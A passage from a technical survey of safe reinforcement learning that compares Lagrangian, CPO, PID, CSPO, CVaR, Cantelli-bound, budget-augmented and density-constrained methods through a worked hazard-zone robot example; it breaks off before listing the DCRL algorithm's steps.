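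The same four people had claimed in 2019 that Lagrangian training converges to the optimal solution. Their theorem bounds the value of $g$, which does converge, but the later paper shows that the policy need not converge.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. They treat it as part of the state, so the policy chooses an action from the current situation and the multiplier's current value. During training, the agent practises with many different values and learns a good response to each. During deployment, the update rule raises the multiplier after a stretch that missed the requirement and lowers it after one that exceeded it, so its value reflects how far the agent has fallen short.

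If some policy meets the requirements by some margin, and the agent's measurements are bounded and unbiased, the long-run average meets every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a simulation with four regions and required shares of 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

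Under the same rule, the robot in the hazard-zone example would enter the zone in every second episode. Over 1,000 episodes it would enter exactly 500 times, whereas a robot that tossed a coin would average 500 entries with a standard deviation of about 16. This is better than the random policy for wear on the wheels, but it doesn't help if the robot runs only once or if the designer objects to the cost of the episodes in which it enters.

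Ordinary Lagrangian training could in principle run during deployment, but it would react slowly because the network has to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier crosses the threshold. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' tests, the multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. A policy that has already learned how to respond to each multiplier value switches immediately.

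### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO does without a price that has to settle over many rounds. It asks, at each update, which nearby policy has the highest estimated return among those with an estimated cost within the limit. To estimate the cost of a policy the agent has not yet run, Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

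Here $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage under the current policy $\pi$, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the state density of the new policy $\pi'$, scaled to sum to 1. The agent has no data from $d^{\pi'}$, so CPO uses the states that the current policy visits. At the current policy, this estimate has the same value and gradient as the true cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, so it is accurate for small policy changes.

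A trust region keeps the changes small. It contains the policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most $\delta$. The update is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\
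& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The hazard-zone example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose the current policy enters with probability 0.2 and leaves with probability 0.5 after each step, so its cost is 0.4. A slightly different policy enters with probability 0.21 and leaves with probability 0.4. Using the old visit counts, CPO would estimate the new policy's cost at 0.5, exactly the limit, but the true cost is $0.21/0.4=0.525$. The estimate is too low because the new policy spends more steps in the zone than the old one, and each of those steps is another chance to stay.

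Achiam and colleagues bound this error. If the current policy is $\pi_k$ and the update has a solution $\pi_{k+1}$, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so with a limit of 25 the bound excludes nothing once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.054. It is a worst case, and typical updates should do much better, but it can't support a safety claim at these settings.

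Achiam and colleagues derive a stricter update that never violates the limit if the first policy satisfies it. The update adds a penalty to both the return and the cost for the size of the policy change. With a discount factor near 1, these penalties are so large that the policy would hardly change. CPO drops them to allow larger steps, so it guarantees only a bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit.

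*TRC* (2023), a paper on a related method, describes how CPO approximates its update in practice by replacing the return and cost estimates with linear functions of the network's parameters and the divergence with a quadratic one. The bound applies to the exact solution, not to this approximation. It also does not account for errors in costs and advantages that the agent has estimated from a limited number of episodes. CPO partly compensates with a line search, which shortens a proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

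Even so, a policy sometimes exceeds the limit by so much that no update inside the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step that reduces the cost as much as possible within the trust region, without regard to the reward. The bound does not cover these steps because it applies only when the update problem has a solution.

CPO learns the mixture without difficulty. If the robot always leaves after one step, the cost estimate is exact for any change in the entry probability. CPO raises that probability to 0.5 and stops, because a further increase would violate the constraint inside the update. Its disadvantages are complexity and computing time. Stooke and colleagues single out the line search as slow, and mention that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in Ray and colleagues' comparison.

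### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues keep the Lagrangian method but change how it updates the multiplier, which is the weight on the cost penalty. The ordinary update adds up past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and on its own it tends to oscillate. Their usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for how fast the error is changing.

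In the hazard-zone example, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the second equation to $\dot\lambda=\alpha(x-0.5)+\beta\dot x$. Combining it with the first gives

$$\ddot x+\beta\,\dot x+\alpha\,(x-0.5)=0.$$

The middle term acts like friction, so the swings die out and the entry probability settles at one half, with a multiplier of 1. The agent is still indifferent between entering and not entering at that multiplier, but the gradient is zero, so the policy stays there. This depends on gradual updates, because an agent that jumped to the best policy for each multiplier would still switch between always and never entering.

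The derivative term raises the penalty weight while the cost is climbing, before it reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability. On a simulated task with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary update, while the PID version damped the oscillations and kept to the limit. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize the ordinary method for correcting violations after they occur.

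### CSPO and SafeMPO

A price has different effects at different points in training. Sometimes a small change in the network's parameters alters the cost a great deal, and sometimes it barely alters it. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adjust for this. Let $e$ be the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and $\nabla e$ its gradient with respect to the parameters. The smallest parameter change that would remove the excess, if the cost were linear, has length $e/\|\nabla e\|$. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) builds a correction from this distance, with the effect of replacing the multiplier by

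$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(e,0)}{\|\nabla e\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the hazard-zone example, an entry probability of 0.9 exceeds the limit by 0.4 and the gradient is 1, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the multiplier immediately rises by 0.2. The correction shrinks with the excess and disappears at the limit, so the solutions of the original problem do not change. It damps the swings only while the cost is above the limit, but in this example that is enough to make them die out.

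Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. They report interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. CSPO's cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four, most clearly on a swimming task where its cost was 30.5. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO also had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit.

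CSPO's results on walking and swimming robots are uneven, although the paper's summary has it "consistently achieving the best returns" there. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, CSPO's return was about 2,008, while Zhang and colleagues' first-order method reached 2,871 with a cost of 20.3. The benefit of the scaling also varies. A method with a similar penalty but no scaling came within the margin of error of CSPO on one navigation task, PointGoal, but fell clearly behind on Ant, a four-legged walker.

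CSPO recovered from violations more slowly where the cost was sensitive to the parameters, because the correction is deliberately weaker there. A simulated humanoid needed an average of 6.2 rounds of training to get back under the limit where the cost was most sensitive, and 2.3 where it was least sensitive. Belouadah and colleagues add that the gradient estimates may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly, as with collisions.

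*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) separates choosing a safer policy from training the network. It first solves a simplified problem without the restrictions of a network. The solution is guaranteed to move closer to the set of allowed policies, though it may not satisfy the limit straight away. A network then learns to copy it. Mattick and colleagues say that this makes training more stable early on, before the agent has learned where the limits lie, and that even their simplest algorithm matches or beats highly tuned alternatives. They also prove that such incremental methods converge to the allowed set. How far that guarantee applies to a trained network presumably depends on how closely the network copies the solution.

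### Tuning the multiplier

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty multiplier automatically, but the designer still has to choose the step size, which controls how fast the multiplier changes. In the hazard-zone example, a step size of 0.2 meant ten rounds at twice the permitted cost before the multiplier passed 1. A step size of 0.002 would make the multiplier's swings a hundred times smaller but stretch those ten rounds to about a thousand. The scale of the rewards also matters. If the designer multiplied all rewards by 100, the right multiplier would be 100 instead of 1, and the same step size would take a hundred times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues propose a correction that makes training insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

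*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how much the appropriate penalty multiplier varies between tasks. Its agents adjust the multiplier, which needs an upper bound, from episode to episode during deployment. To set the bound, the researchers tried eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest that kept the return above 75 per cent of its level without a penalty. This was 1 in a navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in two simulated robot tasks and 30 in two others, including one with the Ant robot.

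PID control adds its own coefficients. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) criticises both the ordinary and the PID update for needing new settings in each environment. It proposes active disturbance rejection control, which continually estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports smoother policy updates without manual tuning. CSPO also has a setting, $\alpha$, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for walking and swimming and 0.3 for navigation. They also offer a rule that sets $\alpha$ automatically from the size of the violation.

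The performance of PID control may depend heavily on the choice of its coefficients. Stooke and colleagues used the method to get what they reported as the best results to date on *Safety Gym*. When Belouadah and colleagues tested it on the successor suite, it kept the cost close to 25 on PointGoal, but its return was only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary Lagrangian method. The tests don't establish the cause, but coefficients that suit one task and not another would produce this kind of result.

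## Can risk measures control the rare bad episodes?

A limit on average cost still allows a few terrible episodes, as policy B shows in the hazard-zone example. To rule them out, the designer has to restrict the distribution of episode cost, not just its mean. Researchers have tried limiting the probability that an episode enters the unsafe set, the average cost of the worst episodes, and the cost of every episode.

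### The probability of entering the unsafe set

Adding up the probabilities of being in the unsafe set $U$ at each step gives an upper bound on the probability of ever entering it, by a rule known as Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{some } s_t\in U)\ \le\ \sum_t \Pr(s_t\in U)\ =\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits to } U].$$

Limiting expected visits to $\delta$ therefore enforces a chance constraint with the same $\delta$, but this limit is much too strict for policies like B, which enter rarely and then stay for many steps.

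Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, avoid this problem by counting failure only once. In their model, entering an unsafe state ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 1 or 0, so its expectation is the probability of failure. If the episode continues after a violation, this still works as long as the state records whether the agent has already entered an unsafe state. In the hazard-zone example, the robot enters the zone at most once, so the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the move into the zone and 0 to later steps. The expected cost is then 1 for policy A and 0.1 for policy B.

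With this cost, a chance constraint is an ordinary limit on expected cost, so the linear programme and the Lagrangian method both apply. The cost must be undiscounted, because discounting understates the probability of failing late.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises $\xi$ times the return minus the risk. It starts at $\xi=0$, which gives the policy with the lowest risk and shows whether any policy can meet the threshold. It then raises $\xi$ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the threshold. They tested it on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them unsafe, where each move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21 and the risk threshold was 0.13. The algorithm's policy met the threshold from all 25 safe cells, whereas a policy trained on reward alone exceeded it from two. They also used the method to control a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid level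 and concentrations had to stay in range with a given probability.

The algorithm considers only deterministic policies, partly because their behaviour is easier to predict. With a threshold of 0.1 in the hazard-zone example, it would choose the bypass for $\xi$ below 1 and always enter for $\xi$ above 1. It would therefore be limited to a return of 1, although the threshold allows entering one time in ten, which gives a return of 1.1. Geibel and Wysotzki call the method heuristic and warn that it may oscillate if the reward is discounted and the risk is not.

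A chance constraint also does not account for how bad a failure is. With a limit of 0.1, policy B is allowed and even optimal, while policy A is forbidden. Once the robot has entered the radiation area, the constraint gives it no reason to leave. This is acceptable for Geibel and Wysotzki's example of a chemical plant that may explode, since nothing done afterward can undo the explosion. A chance constraint is a poor fit for radiation, where the dose depends on how long the exposure lasts.

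The designer also has to distinguish the risk per episode from the risk per step. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) guarantees safety with probability $1-\delta$ at each step, but only $(1-\delta)^K$ over $K$ steps. At $\delta=0.001$, that is about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

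Measures from finance take the size of the cost into account. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the fraction of episodes that counts as the tail. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min\{\eta:\ \Pr(C>\eta)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le d$ is the same as requiring $\Pr(C>d)\le\varepsilon$, so it is a chance constraint on the total cost. VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the costs in the tail are. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the VaR of policy B is 0, because nine tenths of its episodes have zero cost.

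The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost within the tail. For the worst tenth of episodes, the CVaR is 1 under policy A and 10 under policy B, so it ranks the policies in the opposite order from the probability of entering an undesirable state.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of entering the zone | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
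| VaR, worst tenth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst hundredth | 1 | 31.8 | 0 |

Both rankings are valid. Policy A exposes the robot to a little harm every time, and policy B occasionally exposes it to a lot. The designer has to decide which is worse before choosing a risk measure.

To compute CVaR from its definition, one would first have to find where the tail begins. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids this:

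$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

For policy B and the worst tenth, $\nu=5$ gives an expected excess of 0.59 and a total of 10.9. Lowering $\nu$ to 1 gives an excess of 0.9 and a total of 10, which is the minimum. The VaR is always one of the values of $\nu$ that minimize the total. Every $\nu$ gives an upper bound on the CVaR, so if a policy's total is below the limit for some $\nu$, its CVaR is too.

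When violations are very rare, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a stricter limit on the average cost. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes have any cost, the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes contains all of it, so CVaR at that level is the expected cost divided by $\varepsilon$. Limiting CVaR to $d$ therefore limits the average to $\varepsilon d$. For a collision that happens once in ten thousand episodes, limiting the CVaR of the worst hundredth has the same effect as making the average limit a hundred times stricter.

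### Learning from the worst episodes

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, build the formula into the Lagrangian method. In this report's notation, they look for a policy $\pi$, a threshold $\nu$ and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the expression

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]-d\Big).$$

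In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and makes three updates:

1. It raises $\nu$ if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer do. This moves $\nu$ towards the VaR.
2. It changes the policy to increase the return and reduce the excess cost above $\nu$. Only episodes that cost more than $\nu$ affect the safety part of this update.
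3. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit, and lowers it otherwise.

The threshold must change fastest and the multiplier slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy then converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve but which may be worse than the best allowed policy. They assume that episodes have a maximum length, that the action probabilities vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, and that some policy stays strictly below the limit. For a chance constraint on total cost, the algorithm drops $\nu$ and counts the episodes that reach the limit.

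The best action can depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred. If only total cost above 20 counts, an agent that has incurred 19 should be more careful than one that has incurred none. Some versions of the algorithm therefore add to the state a variable that starts at $\nu$ and falls with each cost. If the variable is negative at the end, its absolute value is the excess over $\nu$.

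When CVaR is a limit, the best policy may have to act at random. Chow and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that some deterministic policy with access to the time, the state and the accumulated cost is optimal for the constrained problem. That is true when the agent only has to minimise CVaR, but not when it has to keep CVaR within a limit. In the hazard-zone example, if the limit on the CVaR of the worst tenth is 0.5, the best policy enters with probability 0.05 and leaves after one step, for a return of 1.05. The only deterministic option within the limit is the bypass, with a return of 1.

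Such methods need a lot of data, because most episodes provide little information about the tail. With 100 episodes, for example, the worst 2 per cent is only two episodes. In one of Chow and colleagues' tests, a buyer decides when to purchase goods whose price rises or falls at random, with a limit on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. They used 500,000 sample runs, of which about 25,000 would be in the tail.

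Tangri and Calliess analyse how precisely an agent can estimate the risk of rare bad episodes in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. They use the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of its true value. For CVaR, the mean cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, the relative variance scales as $1/(\varepsilon N)$ with $N$ episodes, so a tail ten times smaller needs ten times as many episodes for the same relative precision. If the agent instead counts the episodes that exceed the limit, the relative variance scales as $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the probability of exceeding it. The estimate therefore becomes less precise as the policy becomes safer, because the agent has fewer violations to learn from.

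### Predicting the tail with a critic

Actor-critic methods train one network to act and another, the critic, to predict what will follow. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of future cost, so it can learn about the tail from every step and not only from the worst finished episodes. Qisong Yang and co-workers took this approach in 2021 with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), a risk-averse version of a standard algorithm. Its safety critic describes future cost by a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and it assumes that the distribution is normal. Under that assumption,

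$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z_\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\varepsilon$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The actor then treats this figure as the cost to keep within the limit.

Episode costs often have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Policy B has a mean cost of 1 and a variance of 18. For the worst tenth of its episodes, the formula gives 8.4 when the true CVaR is 10. For the worst hundredth, it gives 12.3 when the true CVaR is 31.8, so the error is larger where a cautious designer would rely on the formula most. On two simulated robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess found that a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as their trained policies' costs understated the probability of exceeding a limit by factors of about 2 million and 30,000. They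 did not test WCSAC.

In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) do not assume that future cost is normally distributed. Their critic learns to estimate any quantile of the future cost, and averaging its estimates over the upper tail gives the CVaR. They update the Lagrange multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes rather than the critic's estimate, so it still responds to violations when the critic underestimates the cost. "Langevin" refers to the random noise they add when training the reward critics.

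CVaR is still hardest to estimate accurately in small tails. Keswani and colleagues show that if the critic's root-mean-square error over all quantiles is $\Delta$, its CVaR error for the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes is at most $\Delta/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For the worst hundredth, the error could be as large as $10\Delta$.

Keswani and colleagues' method had the lowest cost on seven of ten tasks in their experiments, which used a cost limit of 25. On a task with the four-legged Ant robot, its average cost was 3.6, compared with 10.6 for WCSAC, and its return was higher, at 3,104 against 2,846. These are good results for average episode cost, but comparing CVaR would have more directly tested a method designed to control the tail.

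### Bounding the tail from the mean and variance

One can use the variance without assuming any particular distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that for any cost with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any $k>\mu$,

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(k-\mu)^2}.$$

For policy B and a cost of 20 or more, Cantelli's bound is $18/(18+19^2)$, or 4.7 per cent. The true probability is 1.4 per cent. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives 5 per cent, so the variance helps little. It helps more for a cost of 100 or more, where Cantelli's bound is 0.18 per cent and Markov's is 1 per cent, though the true probability is only about three in a million. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can improve on Cantelli's.

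Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, requires this bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ at the cost limit $d$, which amounts to

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\ \le\ d.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Any policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the corresponding CVaR condition, and any policy that satisfies the CVaR condition also satisfies the VaR condition. The reverse does not hold. Policy B meets the VaR condition at a limit of 16, but the limit must rise to 25.3 for it to meet the CVaR condition and to 30.7 for the Cantelli condition.

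To train on the variance, Canary has to split the squared cost of an episode into a contribution from each step. If $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$ and costs are undiscounted, then

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

Three steps that cost 1 each contribute 1, 3 and 5, which add up to $3^2$. Once $y_t$ is part of the state, an ordinary critic can estimate the sum. The update follows Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), with the mean and the Cantelli condition as constraints inside the trust region.

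Tangri and Calliess allowed at most 2 per cent of episodes to exceed the limit and trained each method 30 times on each of three tasks. Canary met this requirement in all runs on one task and in 87 per cent of runs on the other two. A version of CPO with a CVaR constraint met it in 0, 87 and 53 per cent of runs. Canary's better compliance came with lower reward. On EcoAnt, where a robot must walk on a limited battery, Canary's violation rate was 0.2 per cent, a tenth of what was allowed, and its return was 81, compared with 123 for the CVaR version.

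Some of that safety came from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. On EcoAnt and the navigation task PointGoal, every Canary run ended with the agent violating the Cantelli condition it was trained to satisfy, but most runs still met the 2 per cent requirement.

Canary's estimates are less noisy than those of the other methods because every episode with a cost contributes to the mean and variance. Their relative variance scales as $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the fraction of episodes with any cost. The advantage is large for energy use, which occurs in every episode, but disappears for rare collisions, where an agent may incur no cost in thousands of episodes.

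### A budget for every episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for the strictest condition, that no episode exceeds its cost limit except with probability zero. They treat the limit as a budget and add what remains of it to the state. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs, the remaining budget $z_t$ follows

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

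Without discounting, each cost is subtracted from the budget. With discounting, a later cost uses up less of the original budget, and dividing by $\gamma_c$ expresses what remains in terms of costs at the next step. The agent receives its normal reward while $z_t\ge 0$, and a penalty of $-n$ instead once $z_t<0$. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy, because the method modifies the environment.

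In the hazard-zone example with a budget of 1, the robot uses up its budget after one step in the zone, so it leaves at once, as under policy A. With a budget of 0.5, it must take the bypass, whereas an average limit of 0.5 would let it enter the zone in half of the episodes. With a budget of 10, it may stay for up to ten steps in every episode and has no reason to leave sooner.

The guarantee requires an infinite penalty, which gives any policy with a positive probability of exhausting the budget an expected return of minus infinity. If an optimal policy with a finite expected return exists, it stays within the budget with probability one and has the highest expected return of all policies that do. Costs must be non-negative so that later costs can't restore an exhausted budget.

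Sootla and colleagues train with a large finite penalty $n$, since a computer cannot train with an infinite one. They prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows, provided that the reshaped task cost is bounded and non-negative, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and some continuity conditions hold. But convergence does not guarantee that the policy for any particular $n$ is safe with probability one. Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping on each crossing and taking two steps. The expected return from crossing is $0.999\times 2-0.001n$, which is higher than the bypass's return of 1 whenever $n$ is below 998. With $n=200$, which Sootla and colleagues used for a double pendulum, the robot would cross and exceed its budget in one episode in a thousand.

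The designer also can't just make the penalty $n$ enormous. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly episodes, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1.

The method still did well in their tests, which ran each of five trained policies for 100 episodes. On a pendulum task, no episode exceeded the budget, while CPO and Lagrangian agents exceeded it in some. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but 100 episodes per policy can't establish that. On *Safety Gym* navigation tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget, and in a few others the agent sacrificed task performance to stay within it. A CVaR-constrained agent had more violations on these tasks and failed on a robot-arm task.

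A single policy can work under many limits if it receives the remaining budget as an input. Sootla and colleagues drew the starting budget at random from 5 to 100 during training, and could then choose a budget at deployment without retraining. The method does not ensure safety during training, when the agent has not yet learned what uses up its budget.

### Plans that change midway

CVaR depends on the point in an episode from which it is measured. Suppose an episode starts at site 1 or site 2 with equal probability. Site 2 always costs 1. At site 1, the agent can accept a guaranteed cost of 3 or take a gamble that costs 4 or 0 with equal probability. The designer wants the worst half of all episodes to have a mean cost of at most 2.5.

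If the agent plans to accept the certain cost, the worst half of episodes are those from site 1, with a mean cost of 3. If it plans to gamble, the worst half are the quarter of episodes that cost 4 and another quarter that cost 1, with a mean of 2.5. Only the gamble meets the limit. But if the agent recalculates when it reaches site 1, the worst half of its possible futures costs 4 with the gamble and 3 without it, so it switches to the certain cost. An agent that always recalculates would therefore violate the limit that its original plan satisfied.

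Economists call this time inconsistency. It also affects critics that estimate CVaR from each state onwards. For example, the actor in Keswani and colleagues' method minimises the tail of the cost still to come, while the multiplier depends on the tail over whole episodes. In the two-site example, this actor would choose the certain cost however high the multiplier rose.

Some dynamic-programming methods address this problem with a risk level that changes from state to state. They divide the tail of the distribution of whole-episode outcomes among the possible next states. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the current risk level is the initial level multiplied by one weight for each transition so far.

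Hau and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a flaw in some of these decompositions. The two-site example shows how such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose a fraction $y$ of site 1 episodes and a fraction $1-y$ of site 2 episodes fall in the worst half. The certain cost then contributes $3y$ to the mean of the worst half, the gamble contributes $4\min(y,\tfrac12)$, and site 2 contributes $1-y$. A backward calculation selects the action that contributes less for each $y$, then maximizes the total over $y$. The maximum is at $y=2/3$, where both actions contribute 2, so the calculation gives a CVaR of about 2.33.

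No policy achieves that figure. The calculation lets the agent choose its action after learning how the tail divides between the sites, but the division depends on the action, with $y=1$ for the certain cost and $y=1/2$ for the gamble. Because the two actions tie at $y=2/3$, the calculation may also return the certain cost, whose true CVaR is 3. A finer grid of risk levels would not help, since the calculation is already exact.

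Chow and colleagues' formulation avoids this error by keeping $\nu$ fixed throughout the episode. With $\nu=1$, the agent at site 1 compares the expected amount by which the cost exceeds 1, which is 2 for the certain cost and 1.5 for the gamble, so it gambles as planned. However, this choice looks reckless to anyone at site 1, who sees the agent risk a cost of 4 when it could have accepted a certain cost of 3. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the limit is meant to protect the operator, who bears the cost of all episodes, or the people at the site.

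## What does limiting state densities add?

Some safety requirements concern particular places or conditions. A charging station has room for only so many cars, and a motor can run hot for a short time but not for long. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose limiting the state density directly, which means limiting the expected number of visits to each state. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

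$$\rho_{\min}(s)\le\rho^\pi(s)\le\rho_{\max}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

An upper bound on a state's density stops the agent from visiting that state too often, and an upper bound of zero forbids the state. A lower bound makes the agent visit a state often enough, for example when delivery vans must call at every depot. Where the designer has no requirement, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is infinity.

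### From stability proofs to state values

In 2001 Anders Rantzer introduced density functions to control theory as a counterpart to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a resting point. Other control theorists set limits on densities. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) cites several papers on upper bounds on the density of Markov chains, and *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (2016) designs transition probabilities that keep a group of agents within such limits at every time step.

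Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, connected densities to the value functions of reinforcement learning. The connection follows from the linear programme for average cost without its cost limit. Give the flow equation of each state a multiplier $V(s)$ and add it to the objective:

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\sum_s V(s)\Big(\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')-\sum_a\rho(s,a)\Big).$$

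Collecting the terms that multiply each $\rho(s,a)$ gives

$$\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)+\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)\Big).$$

At the optimum, the expression in brackets is zero for every action the policy uses and at most zero for the others. This condition is Bellman's equation for the optimal value function, so the multiplier $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$. The first sum is the expected return calculated from values, and it equals the return calculated from densities. Chen and Ames call the two problems dual and prove that there is no duality gap.

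Chen and Ames also proved a continuous-time version and tested it on a real Segway with a pole on one side. With the Segway's usual controller, the pole would have hit an obstacle. They required zero density in the danger area and computed a new controller, which accelerated the Segway before the obstacle so that the tip of the pole tilted down and missed it.

Qin and colleagues describe themselves as the first to introduce the density-constrained problem. Chen and Ames had already solved Markov decision processes with upper bounds on density, but they assumed a known model. Qin and colleagues added a way to learn from trial and error.

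### A separate price for each state

Density bounds fit into the same derivation. Give each upper bound a multiplier $\sigma_+(s)\ge 0$ and each lower bound a multiplier $\sigma_-(s)\ge 0$, and add

$$\sum_s\sigma_+(s)\big(\rho_{\max}(s)-\rho(s)\big)+\sum_s\sigma_-(s)\big(\rho(s)-\rho_{\min}(s)\big).$$

The density of a state is the sum of its state-action densities, so every visit to $s$ now subtracts $\sigma_+(s)$ and adds $\sigma_-(s)$, whatever action the agent takes there. The terms that contain only the bounds don't depend on the policy. For fixed multipliers, the agent therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

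$$r(s,a)+\sigma_-(s)-\sigma_+(s).$$

The agent receives a penalty in states it visits too often and a bonus in states it visits too rarely. In the hazard-zone example, suppose the designer caps the zone's density at 0.5. The right penalty is 1 per step in the zone, the same as the Lagrange multiplier for an average-cost limit of 0.5, because each step in the zone has a cost of 1.

The algorithm of Qin and colleagues, which they call DCRL, starts with all multipliers at zero and repeats four steps:

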